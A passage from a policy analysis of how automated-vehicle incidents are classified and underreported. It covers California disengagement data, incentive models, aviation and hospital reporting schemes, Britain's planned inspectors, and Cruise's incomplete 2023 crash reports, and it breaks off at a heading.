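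Repetition is a more basic problem. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, found only 312 different descriptions in the 6,584 reports for 2023, or one for every 21 reports, because companies were filling in templates. Ward used one algorithm to find topics in the 312 descriptions and another to sort them into eight clusters, then named the clusters by hand. Three of the names are "Complex Navigation Difficulties", "Varied Navigation and Control Issues" and "Specific Navigation Challenges", and it is hard to see how an engineer would treat these clusters differently. More than half of the reports fell into one cluster, for unsafe behaviour. Ward attributed 1,926 of the reports in that cluster to wrong predictions that led to a poor motion plan.

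That last figure is useful, but an algorithm that groups templates may partly be sorting reports by the company that wrote them. If a company uses one sentence for hundreds of takeovers, no later analysis can recover the differences between them.

Crash reports contain more detailed accounts. In *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021) coded the order of events in each crash instead of looking for a cause. They studied the 168 Californian crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the vehicle was driving itself until the crash or a disengagement just before it. They broke the narratives into 497 events and gave each event one of 35 labels, such as "AV stops" or "second vehicle passes on the right".

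The researchers compared each pair of crashes by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of events into the other. For example, "stop, other vehicle passes on the right, other vehicle hits AV" is one insertion away from "stop, accelerate, other vehicle passes on the right, other vehicle hits AV". A clustering algorithm then used these counts to sort the crashes into seven groups.

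In 92% of the crashes, another road user hit the automated vehicle, and in 40% this happened after the vehicle had stopped. The label "rear-end collision" leaves out this order of events. Knowing the order lets engineers look at how the vehicle stopped and whether following drivers could have expected the stop, but it doesn't show why the vehicle stopped.

Disengagements occurred in 41 of the crashes. Song and colleagues attributed 19 of these to the driver's precaution, 16 to a reckless road user and none to a fault in perception, hardware or software. Zhang and colleagues studied a broader set of disengagements and found that about three quarters of the causes lay in the system. The difference may be real, because crashes in which someone else hits the vehicle are not a representative sample of disengagements. But it may also reflect the categories, which each team had to invent because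 California provided none.

### Would two people choose the same category?

Teams that invent their own categories can get different results from overlapping data. Song and colleagues note that an earlier study by Boggs and colleagues attributed 7% of disengagements to control problems. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the share is 25%. The categories don't explain the whole gap, because Boggs's team used reports only up to November 2018 and the two teams filtered reports differently. Still, a regulator asking whether control was a major problem would get a different answer from each study.

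Agreement within one team can be high. Zhang and colleagues scored their student workers on how consistently they labelled the text, and all the scores were above 0.9 out of 1. The lowest was for phrases that serve as both a cause and an effect. These scores show that the students read the sentences in much the same way, but they don't measure whether the sentences gave the right cause.

Simple percentages also exaggerate agreement when one category is very common. Suppose two analysts each code 100 events as "software" or "construction", and each chooses "software" 90 times. They agree on 84 software events and 4 construction events, which is 88% agreement. If they had assigned the labels at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on 82%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

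kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. At least one analyst chose "construction" for 16 events, but the analysts agreed on only four of those. The findings of any study that used these data to examine construction zones would therefore depend largely on who had coded the events.

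A company can easily test whether its categories are applied consistently by having two people independently classify the same hundred events. Where they disagree, the company should rewrite the definitions or merge the categories, then repeat the test with new events.

### The United Nations rules

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted Regulation No. 185 on the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle regulations. Japan's representative explained at a meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. How companies classify events therefore matters a great deal under these rules.

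The rules use the word *occurrence* for the events that manufacturers monitor and report. The draft guidance of May 2026, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), includes reporting templates and classifies occurrences by seriousness, with thresholds for *critical occurrences*. It also divides the system's driving performance into nominal, critical and failure situations, which is closer to a classification by circumstance.

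That second division could help classify the left turn in front of a motorcycle, which California's definition of a system failure may or may not cover. On a natural reading of the UN terms, the turn is a critical situation without a failure, so an analyst can record the danger without claiming that anything malfunctioned.

### Schemes for AI incidents in general

Taxonomies for AI as a whole have to cover chatbots and hiring software as well as cars, so they mostly begin with harm.

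The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an *AI incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, human or legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an *AI hazard*. The OECD's 2025 framework for reporting incidents adds 29 criteria, including details of the harm, the economic setting and the AI system.

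The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, asks whether an identifiable person, organization or thing suffered harm that can be linked directly to the behaviour of an AI system. It separates tangible harm, such as injury or damage, from intangible harm, such as discrimination. For tangible harm, it also distinguishes actual harm from near misses.

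The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases, drawn largely from news reports, in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Analysts can apply several taxonomies to the same case, including CSET's. Another taxonomy records the system's goal, the methods it used and the technical failures behind the event. Analysts mark each of these as known or potential, because outsiders rarely know how a system works. Company taxonomies could usefully copy this distinction, since the first explanation of an incident is often a guess.

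### One event under four schemes

Suppose a robotaxi under test drives between two widely spaced cones into a lane that a road crew has closed. It stops four metres from a parked digger, and a worker jumps back. The safety driver takes over and reverses out. Nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. The company later finds that its map showed the lane as open, and that the software had detected both cones but planned a path between them.

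| Scheme | Classification | What it reveals | What it hides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's 2026 categories | "Construction", "software issue" or both | Where and when it happened, and the company's account of the cause | How close the worker was, unless the company mentions it |
| Song and colleagues' event labels | AV decelerates, AV stops, AV disengages | The order of events | The entry into the closed lane |
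| OECD definitions | AI hazard | That harm was plausible but did not occur | The map, the cones and the planning error |
| AI Incident Database's goals, methods and failures | Automated driving, with a potential failure to handle an unfamiliar scene | A technical explanation and how certain it is | How serious the event could have been |

The company might not report the event to California if it decides that planning a bad path was not a software malfunction. If it does report the event, it chooses whether to emphasize "construction", which directs attention to the road crew's cones, or "software issue", which directs attention to the company's planner.

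Song and colleagues' list of event labels includes one for another road user running a red light or a stop sign but none for the automated vehicle breaking a rule, because they built the list from crashes. Without a new label, a sequence in which the automated vehicle breaks a rule, stops and is taken over looks like an ordinary stop followed by a takeover. Any taxonomy built from past events will have gaps like this, so analysts need an "other" category, and someone should read what ends up in it.

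Under the OECD's definitions, the hazard would have been an incident if the car had crushed a cone, since that is harm to property, even though the driving error would have been the same. The distinction helps in counting harm, but an engineer looking for similar events would have to search both hazards and incidents.

### The case for and against a single root cause

Many incident forms allow only one root cause. This is practical because investigators have to reach a conclusion, one team is responsible for the fix, and the category percentages add up to 100%. If a form lets investigators tick every cause, they may do so, and it's hard to know where to start with a list of nine causes.

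But most incidents happen only when several things go wrong. Song and colleagues cite a 1979 study of 2,000 traffic crashes that found more than one cause in half of them. In the closed-lane case, either a correct map or a better planner might have prevented the event. Whoever names one of these as the root cause is choosing where to stop investigating, and a company will be tempted to stop at a cause outside its control.

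Recording only one cause per incident can also lead engineers to fix the wrong thing. Suppose a fleet enters closed lanes 100 times. In 45 cases, the error required both an outdated map and poor planning. Another 25 involved only the map, and 30 only the planner. If analysts pick the map whenever both contributed, a chart of causes will show 70 map errors and 30 planning errors. Fixing the planner would have prevented 75 events and fixing the map 70, but the chart makes the planner fix look less than half as valuable.

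It is better to split the question into two fields. One should give a single answer, the team responsible for the next action. The other should list every factor whose absence would probably have prevented the event. California's abandoned scheme of one primary and one secondary cause was a reasonable compromise, but in the closed-lane case it would have left no room for a third factor, such as a test programme that did not include widely spaced cones.

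### Recording how the event was detected

A taxonomy should also record who or what noticed the event. The old disengagement reports recorded whether the system, the driver or someone else had initiated the disengagement. The required fields for system failures omit this, so an official can't tell whether the car requested help or the driver noticed the problem unaided. The second case is more worrying because a driverless car would have kept going.

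In Zhang and colleagues' data, drivers started 97% of the disengagements attributed to control. If a company removed its safety drivers, its count of control problems could therefore fall sharply even if its cars had not improved.

Detection data can give a rough estimate of how many events nobody noticed. Suppose a search for hard braking finds 60 entries into closed lanes, requests for remote assistance reveal 40, and 24 events appear in both sets. The remote assistance requests include 40% of the events that the braking search found. If the two channels work independently, the requests should also include about 40% of all such events, so the total is about 100. The company has found 76 of them and missed about 24. Both channels probably detect the more dramatic events, which would make 24 too low. The method also works only if the record lists every channel that detected an event, not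 just the first.

The field can expose people who report events. Any manager with a shift schedule can identify an employee from "Reported by safety driver", a date and a place, and that employee may hesitate to report the next event. The company can avoid most of this by recording only the type of channel in the shared log and keeping names elsewhere. The field adds little work, because software can fill it in for automatic triggers and a person reporting an event can quickly choose from a short list.

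## Underreporting: incentives and remedies

Even a well-drafted reporting rule depends on companies to apply it. The company usually holds most of the evidence about an incident and bears most of the burden of reporting it.

### Four ways an event goes unreported

If a robotaxi in commercial service brushes a cyclist at low speed and the cyclist rides on, the contact could stay out of the federal data for very different reasons.

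- *Not noticing.* The touch is too light for the car's sensors to register, and nobody calls the company.
- *Choosing not to look.* An engineer proposes searching old logs for light contacts. A manager refuses, because anything the search found would start NHTSA's five-day clock.
- *Classifying the event below the threshold.* An analyst watches the video, sees no injury or scratch, and decides that the bump was not a crash.
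- *Hiding.* The cyclist phones to report a bruise, and a manager tells staff not to file.

Of the four cases, only hiding clearly breaks the standing order. NHTSA doesn't require companies to seek information they lack, and the analyst may well be right about the bump. All four look the same to an outsider because no report arrives. A larger fine might stop the manager who hides the bruise, but it can't get a contact reported if nobody noticed it.

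### When hiding is cheaper

A simple model shows what a company would do if it considered only cost. Reporting an event costs *r*, which includes staff time, bad publicity and any restriction on service. If the company hides the event, someone discovers it with probability *q*, and the company then pays *r* anyway plus a penalty *s*. Reporting is cheaper when

r < q(r + s)

Suppose reporting an event costs $2 million (*r*) and being caught hiding it costs an additional $20 million (*s*), for a total of $22 million. If the chance of discovery (*q*) is 5%, hiding costs $1.1 million on average, which is less than reporting, but at 10% the average rises to $2.2 million. Reporting becomes cheaper when *q* is just over 9%.

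A regulator that can't raise *q* above 5% could instead raise the penalty above $38 million or reduce the cost of reporting to below about $1.05 million.

NHTSA's fines are smaller than the one in the example unless a company stays silent for a long time. At the maximum of $27,874 a day, the fine for withholding one report for a year would be about $10.2 million. With *r* still at $2 million, reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery exceeded 16%. But a company caught hiding a crash could also lose its permit, which could cost far more than the fine.

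The model so far leaves out learning. Engineers who have to keep an event quiet can't discuss it freely or put it in the shared log. If handling the event openly is worth *v* more to the company than handling it in secret, reporting is cheaper when

r − v < q(r + s)

With *v* at $1 million, the company would report even if *q* were 5%. But *v* includes only the company's own gain. A rival whose cars have the same fault might gain as much from the report, and the company has no financial reason to consider that benefit.

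A company can also lower *q* by keeping fewer records. Suppose the chance of discovery is 10% with full logs and 4% if the company deletes most of them. At 4%, hiding an incident costs $0.88 million on average, less than half the cost of reporting it. A company that never learns of the incident pays even less on average. If *s* applies only when a company withholds what it knows, this company pays only *r* if someone else discovers the incident, which averages $80,000 at the same 4% chance.

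Increasing *s* doesn't change that last figure. A heavier penalty for hiding events can even give a company more reason to avoid learning about them, because knowing about one exposes it to the penalty. The law would also have to punish companies for failing to keep records or to search them. Without such a law, a company's main reason to keep good logs is that it needs them to find its own faults.

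### Self-reporting in theory and in a large company

Economists have a standard answer to hiding. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to a model in which an authority catches only some offenders. The authority can set the penalty for self-reporting slightly below what silence would cost an offender on average. In the example with *q* at 5%, silence costs $1.1 million, so a regulator would aim to make reporting cost, say, $1 million.

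Companies would then report, and each fault would still cost them nearly as much as before, so they would have almost the same reason to prevent it. Kaplow and Shavell identify two further advantages: the authority saves money because it doesn't have to detect people who report themselves, and those people bear a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one. A company would pay a certain $1 million instead of facing a one-in-twenty chance of paying $22 million.

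The argument for leniency toward offenders who report themselves is a good reply to the objection that leniency must reward bad driving, but it assumes that the offender knows what happened, decides whether to report it and bears the consequences. In a company, different people do these things. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) treat two of these complications as separate extensions of the basic theory: the principal-agent relationship, here between a company and its employee, and imperfect knowledge of the likelihood and size of sanctions.

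Suppose a safety driver will lose a $5,000 bonus by reporting a near miss. If the driver hides it and someone finds out, the driver loses the bonus and another $40,000 in pay while looking for a new job. At a 10% chance of discovery, hiding the near miss costs the driver $4,500 on average, slightly less than the $5,000 lost by reporting it. The company in the first example wants the event reported at the same 10% chance. Raising the company's fine won't change the driver's choice unless managers also change the bonus.

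Neither the driver nor the company lawyer knows how likely an unreported event is to be discovered. The driver may assume that nobody reviews the video, while the lawyer may assume that everything comes out eventually. They may also disagree about whether the rule covers the event, a possibility the simple model leaves out.

Having many employees makes it riskier to hide an incident outright. If each person who knows about an incident has a 1% chance of revealing it, independently of the others, the chance that someone reveals it is about 5% if five people know and 18% if twenty do. A company that wants to report fewer incidents would do better with methods that require no secret, such as reading the reporting rule narrowly or not searching for reportable events. These methods are probably more common than hiding incidents and certainly harder to punish.

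### What hospitals and workplaces missed

Measuring underreporting requires a second source of information that doesn't depend on the people who were supposed to report. Hospitals can use their patients' medical records.

The Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the US health department identified 299 harm events in a nationally representative sample of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, according to OR Manager's *Nearly half of hospital patient harm events go unreported, OIG reveals* (2025). It then asked hospitals whether their own systems had picked up the events, and in 2023, 154 hospitals returned surveys about 266 of them. The hospitals' incident reporting and surveillance systems did not contain 49% of the events, and for another 16% the answer was unclear, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025).

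That left 94 events that hospitals had clearly captured. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these to an outside body, and that hospitals reported five. Most of the loss happened well before external reporting, inside the hospital. The main report, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, also found that hospitals did not investigate every event they had captured.

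Fear may not have been the main reason for not reporting. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. Promising immunity would do little to make nurses report events that they don't classify as harm. However, the hospitals gave these explanations to a government inspector about five years after the events, and few would have volunteered that someone had hidden an event.

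Insurance claims can serve as the second source for workplace injuries. In 2008, the psychologists Tahira Probst, Ty Brubaker and Anthony Barsotti compared the official injury logs of 38 companies at a large American construction site with medical claims. Companies whose workers rated the safety climate as poor had failed to log 81% of the injuries they should have recorded, compared with 47% at companies whose workers rated it as good. A poor climate may discourage workers from reporting, but careless managers could also cause both the poor climate and the poor records.

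Little research has tested whether bonuses for low injury rates discourage reporting. Many employers offer such rewards, which give a whole team a reason not to report a sprained wrist. In 2012, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, could find only two studies of how these schemes affect reporting, and neither detected an effect. Experts still told the office that the rewards could discourage reporting, and the incentive is obvious enough that a robotaxi company would be unwise to pay its safety drivers for having few takeovers.

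### Immunity for prompt reports

For half a century, American aviation has offered limited immunity to people who report their own mistakes. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly crashed after misunderstanding the same approach. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from a pilots' association, traces the reporting scheme to a 1974 crash investigation that revealed how little information people in aviation were sharing.

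Under the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else can report actual or potential problems to NASA, which acts as a third party. The FAA, which licenses pilots and can punish them, doesn't receive the reports itself.

The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot meets the conditions. NASA lists the main ones:

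- the violation was inadvertent;
- the pilot has had no other finding of a violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot filed the report within ten days.

CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a training guide, adds that the waiver excludes accidents, criminal offences and events that show a lack of competence. Reports of accidents or crimes also lose their confidentiality, and NASA passes them to the responsible agency with the reporter's name attached.

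AOPA says that pilots often file to obtain the waiver, which suggests that immunity brings in reports. This doesn't show how many of those reports contain new information, or how many pilots would have filed without protection. The number of reports also isn't an error rate, because a pilot who thinks the FAA has already noticed a mistake has more reason to file than one who thinks no one noticed.

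The conditions for immunity were written for individual pilots and would need to change for robotaxis. A pilot can easily go five years without a violation, but a fleet of several thousand cars would probably have one within five weeks. A company's immunity should depend on the event rather than its past record. A regulator could waive the fine if the company reported within ten days, kept the sensor data and searched its logs for similar events. The waiver should not cover a fault the company already knew about and hadn't fixed. Otherwise, a company could repeatedly avoid fines for the same dangerous left turn by reporting it each time.

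A regulator controls only part of the cost of reporting. If $1.5 million of the $2 million in the example comes from bad publicity and lost customers, reporting would still cost $1.5 million even if the regulator waived every fine. With *q* at 5%, hiding would cost about $1.08 million, so it would still be cheaper. Keeping near-miss reports confidential would lower the cost of reporting further, but the public would learn less.

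A regulator cannot promise to leave a company's service unrestricted, since it may have to restrict dangerous cars at once. It could promise not to add a punishment to the restriction, and to lift the restriction once the company shows that its fix works.

### Britain's no-blame inspectors

Britain plans to separate learning from enforcement by assigning them to different people. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles. Their main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of harm from these vehicles, and the Act states that it is "no part of that purpose to establish blame or liability" in a particular incident.

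The Department for Transport's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework* sets out how this might work. The inspectors would be civil servants who investigate independently, on the model of Britain's existing branches for air, marine and rail accidents. They could investigate a near miss, a pattern of near misses across a system, or an unsafe manoeuvre that followed a sensor error, even without suspecting that the vehicle was at fault. They could demand evidence and enter premises if a company refused to cooperate. They would publish reports and make non-binding recommendations.

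A separate *in-use regulator* would monitor whether vehicles and companies still meet their legal requirements, and could impose sanctions. The department proposes a firewall that would stop this regulator from obtaining evidence from the inspectors. *In use monitoring of AVs*, by the British transport research company TRL, proposes a similar division, with an independent investigator who would work separately from the police and the regulator.

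The firewall can protect candid accounts, such as an engineer's explanation of why nobody tested for cyclists hidden by vans. People stop giving such explanations when a prosecutor might hear them. The physical facts of an incident remain available for enforcement, as they should. The regulator can demand the same sensor logs directly from the company, and it can read the inspectors' published report to find out which logs to ask for.

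In the British design, the police and the in-use regulator keep their powers, so they can still act against a negligent company even though the inquiry assigns no blame. The non-binding recommendations are a bigger weakness than the no-blame rule, because a company could ignore even a sensible one. The government could reduce this risk without giving inspectors enforcement powers by requiring each recipient to publish, within a fixed time, what it will do and why.

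These inspectors are still only planned. The relevant section was not in force when the Act became law, and the government still has to write the detailed regulations. The call for evidence ran from December 4, 2025 to March 5, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*. A minister said in December 2025 that full implementation was on track for the second half of 2027 (Parallel Parliament, *Driverless Vehicles*, 2025). Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) summarizes a June 2026 letter that gives the date as late 2027.

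Enforcement has had more recent attention. On November 25, 2026, the transport minister Justin Madders confirmed to MPs that the framework would include continued monitoring of vehicles on the road (Salisbury, 2026, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*).

Britain's record with a related body is a reason for caution about the timetable. The government proposed a Road Safety Investigation Branch for all road traffic in 2022 and scaled the plan back in 2024. It then promised a "data-led" version in the Department for Transport's *Road Safety Strategy* of January 2026. Highways Magazine's *Official figures show patchy progress road safety* found that little had happened since. That branch would study collision patterns across all traffic, so it would not replace inspectors who can investigate a single robotaxi's near miss in detail.

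### Making silence more expensive

Britain's Act also punishes companies more severely for misleading the government about safety than for a traffic violation. If an authorised vehicle runs a red light, the company may face civil sanctions, which can require it to pay a fine, compensate people or take steps to prevent a repeat. Giving false safety information or withholding it is a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a certain kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

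The penalty for hiding an incident is rightly heavier than the penalty for the incident itself, because a company that expects a modest fine for running a red light and a criminal trial for hiding it has good reason to report it. When a company commits the offence of hiding an incident, the Act also holds liable the person it nominated as responsible for the information and any senior manager who consented to the offence or connived in it.

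Such penalties might encourage managers to know as little as possible. The Act partly guards against this because nominated individuals, to defend themselves, must prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. That would be difficult for someone who had refused to search the logs. Severe penalties can also produce many trivial reports and may lead engineers to route every awkward question through a lawyer. A clear reporting threshold would limit the trivial reports, but the reliance on lawyers is harder to prevent.

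**Independent detection.** A regulator can raise *q* by collecting evidence that the company doesn't control. California's police notices do this for traffic violations. Britain's in-use regulator may use camera data, public complaints, and information from police and highway authorities. The hospital study suggests a more systematic approach, in which the regulator takes a list of collisions from police or ambulance records and checks how many the company reported.

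Outsiders mostly see dramatic events, such as a robotaxi in front of a fire engine. They are much less likely to spot a car that responded to a cyclist one second late. They also make mistakes, so a company should be able to correct a complaint that blames its car for somebody else's crash. But even an incomplete list of outsiders' reports can show that a company's own records are worse.

If software automatically logs every event above a threshold, no employee has to decide whether to report it. Logging can catch events that people miss, and it makes events harder to hide because someone would have to delete an entry. It also removes the driver's $5,000 dilemma for any event the car detects.

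The company still writes the software and chooses what triggers it, so a manager who wants to avoid finding incidents can set the threshold too high. A regulator should therefore specify a minimum set of triggers and require companies to log every change to them. Staff may also object if cabin cameras make them feel watched. Limiting who can see the footage, and barring managers from using it to punish honest mistakes, would address most of this objection.

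An auditor can check whether the log is complete and whether the company classified its entries correctly. Suppose a log contains 1,000 light contacts, 20 of which the company should have reported but did not. If the auditor reviews 100 contacts at random, each of those 20 has only a 10% chance of being selected, but the chance of finding at least one is about 88%.

The company's incentive to report depends heavily on what the auditor does after finding an omission. If the company is penalized only for omissions in the sample, *q* is 10% for each event. If a single discovery leads the auditor to review the whole log, *q* rises to 88% for all 20 events. Regulators should therefore announce in advance that one serious omission will trigger a full review. They could allow for honest disagreements over classification by penalizing only decisions that no reasonable analyst would have made.

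An audit of a company's log can't find events the company never recorded, so the auditor also needs a list of events from outside sources. The regulator should choose the auditor, because an auditor whom the company selects and pays has an incentive to report favorable findings.

**Protected whistleblowers** who know about a hidden event can raise *q* more than any audit. A 2015 law lets NHTSA pay insiders at vehicle and parts manufacturers or dealerships 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. A $20 million penalty would bring a whistleblower $2 million to $6 million, enough to compensate for a damaged career.

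Large rewards may tempt an employee to wait while a violation grows, and some accusations will be wrong. Rewards for reporting violations also don't cover near misses that companies have no duty to report. For these, a company needs an internal reporting channel that bypasses the employee's manager. Legal protection against dismissal helps, but managers can punish people in ways that are hard to prove, such as worse shifts or a stalled promotion. Anonymity protects employees better when the details of the event don't identify them.

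Until 2025, NHTSA required companies with no incidents to report to confirm this every month. Under such a rule, a company that hides an incident has to make a false statement instead of just staying silent. The filing also takes little time. If all 106 companies spent half an hour on it every month, they would spend a combined 636 hours a year, about 3% of the time NHTSA expects the standing order to take.

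A stronger objection to requiring a signature is that people sign routine forms without checking them. A signature also covers only what the signer knows, so a company that never looks for incidents can truthfully report that it found none. A useful form would ask which logs and complaints the company had searched that month, so that an auditor could test its claim to have found nothing.

Immunity and penalties work much better together than separately. A company offered only immunity has little reason to report an event that nobody else will discover, while penalties alone encourage it not to look for events at all. For robotaxis, the most promising combination is probably automatic logging with a legal duty to keep the logs, random audits, and a waiver of fines for prompt reports. The duty to keep logs matters most, because without it a company can avoid the other measures.

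### When more reports are good news

If these remedies work, they will all make the numbers look worse at first. The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the share reported, so it can rise because more events happen or because people report a larger share of them.

The hospital data show how large the effect can be. In 2012, the inspectors found that hospitals failed to capture 86% of patient safety events, according to TechTarget, compared with 49% in the 2025 report. If there were 1,000 harm events in each period, hospitals would have captured 140 in the first and at least 350 in the second, counting every unclear case as missed. Recorded harm would have been at least 2.5 times as high with no increase in actual harm. If actual harm had fallen by half, the recorded number would still have risen from 140 to at least 175.

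The same thing can happen when comparing teams. In 1996, Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations at Harvard, published a study of medication errors in eight hospital units. She had expected the better-led teams to make fewer errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. She attributed this to their members feeling safer discussing mistakes. Eight units are too few to establish a general rule, but the study shows how a hospital that judged teams by recorded errors could punish its best one.

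A rise in reports can also mean worse driving, which a company could easily excuse as better reporting. Outside evidence helps distinguish the two. Suppose a robotaxi company's near-miss reports rise from 40 to 90 per million miles. Police and other road users independently notice some near misses, and the share of these that appear in the company's log rises from 50% to 90% over the same period. If the log covers other near misses equally well, the actual rate rose from about 80 to 100 per million miles. Most of the increase in reports came from better reporting, but the driving seems to have become somewhat worse too.

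Crashes severe enough to deploy an air bag provide another check because they are hard to overlook or hide. If near-miss reports double while air-bag crashes per mile stay level, better reporting is the more likely explanation, although a fleet may need many millions of miles to measure its crash rate reliably. A company that wants to pay bonuses for safety could base them on the share of independently discovered events that its staff had already logged, because nobody can raise that share by withholding reports.

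## Withheld, late and redacted reports: Cruise and Tesla

A company can file a crash report and still prevent others from learning from it. Cruise left the worst part of a 2023 crash out of its first two federal reports. NHTSA suspects that Tesla filed more than a hundred crash reports late. Tesla also redacted the public descriptions of its robotaxi crashes for most of a year.

### The San Francisco crash

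At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against a red light. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull the car out of traffic. The car dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres) at roughly 7 mph.

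The fullest account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) commissioned with its owner, General Motors (GM), and filed with the CPUC. According to the report's timeline, as given in Luu's detailed notes, Cruise had programmed the car to travel up to 100 feet in such a manoeuvre. It stopped early only because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the software mistook this for a faulty wheel-speed sensor.

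Cruise learned most of this quickly. A contractor photographed a trail of blood at the scene. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer wrote in the company's chat channel that the car had moved again after the collision, and by 6:28 a.m. staff had a link to a 45-second video showing the dragging. More than 100 employees had heard about it before Cruise's first meeting with officials that morning.

### What each agency was shown

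| Audience | First briefing, October 3 | What Cruise showed or told them | When they received or saw the full video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mayor's office | 10:05 a.m. | Video with connection problems; no mention of the dragging | Unclear |
| NHTSA | 10:30 a.m. | Video that cut out before the car moved again; no mention of the dragging | 1:40 p.m. that day |
| DMV and highway patrol | 11:30 a.m. | Disputed video; no mention of the dragging | October 13, at the latest |
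| CPUC | About 12:30 p.m. | Phone call; no mention of the dragging | October 19 |
| City transport, police and fire officials | 3:30 p.m. | Full video, several times; staff answered questions about the dragging | At the meeting |

The DMV maintains that the video it saw on October 3 ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff who could remember the video thought it was the full version, but one agreed with the DMV, and a search of the presenter's computer did not establish which version was shown.

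The CPUC call is also in dispute. In a sworn declaration published by CPUC (2023), the analyst who took the call said the Cruise employee had described the car as stopping immediately and had not offered video. The employee says he did offer it, and an internal message from October 10, before the dispute began, supports him. But the analyst's memory of an immediate stop fits wording that Cruise's press team had drafted overnight, before it knew about the dragging.

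The video played properly at the meeting with city officials, and it was enough for them to notice the second movement. They asked to see the movement again and questioned Cruise about it. Two of the four Cruise employees present were watching the full video for the first time.

### What the written reports left out

A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the one-day report that NHTSA required at the time. He sent it to two company lawyers and the communications director. There were small changes to the wording, such as "launching" the pedestrian in front of the car becoming "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. Both lawyers had attended the NHTSA briefing that morning and knew that the car had moved again.

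Some Cruise employees told the law firm that they thought the narrative only had to cover the collision itself. That is hard to reconcile with NHTSA's form, which asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

The ten-day report also omitted the dragging. The paralegal asked colleagues for updates, especially on the woman's condition. One replied that there were none, referring only to her condition, but the paralegal thought this meant there were no updates of any kind. He filed the report on October 11, five days after *Forbes* published an article about the dragging, and stated in it that there were no updates.

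Cruise first described the second movement in a crash report to NHTSA on November 3, after GM pressed it to. Cruise wrote that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward", but did not say how far.

NHTSA already had the video, so the omission delayed its staff by only a few hours, but it mattered more to people who relied on the written reports. Leaving out the car's second movement made the crash look like one that a hit-and-run driver caused and a robotaxi could not avoid. An engineer at another company who read only those reports would have had no reason to check what their own cars do when someone is lying underneath.

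Cruise's written reports to the state also had gaps. It sent the DMV a form that covers only insurance details, because it had concluded that the DMV's crash form for autonomous vehicles, which asks for a description, applied only to vehicles operating under a testing permit. This car was operating under a deployment permit. California changed this in its 2026 rules, which require crash reports under both permits. The written summary that Cruise gave the CPUC on October 19 mentioned the attempt to pull over but not the dragging.

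### Penalties and the lost permit

On October 24, 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The fines came later:

- The CPUC approved a penalty of $112,500 in June 2024, the most it could impose, according to Claims Journal (2024). It charged $7,500 for each of the 15 days during which Cruise had withheld information. Cruise had first offered $75,000.
- Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024.
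- Cruise agreed in November 2024 to pay a criminal fine of $500,000, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that Cruise cooperated and set up a compliance programme.

Together these penalties come to about $2.1 million, which is little compared with the damage to the business. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, and GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of its nearly 4,000 employees, according to Fortune (2024). However, the DMV based the suspension on both the car's behavior and Cruise's failure to disclose it, so nobody can say how much of the damage Cruise would have avoided by being candid. A rival company might even conclude that the DMV would have suspended Cruise's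 permit for the crash alone.

The consent order also required Cruise to report its mileage by zip code, its software updates and its cars' known traffic violations, normally every 90 days. This data is much better for learning than what the standing order provides. NHTSA has declined to collect mileage from the rest of the industry. Cruise also reviewed its older crash reports and added missing details about the ADS to four of them, all about low-speed crashes.

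### Did Cruise mean to hide the dragging?

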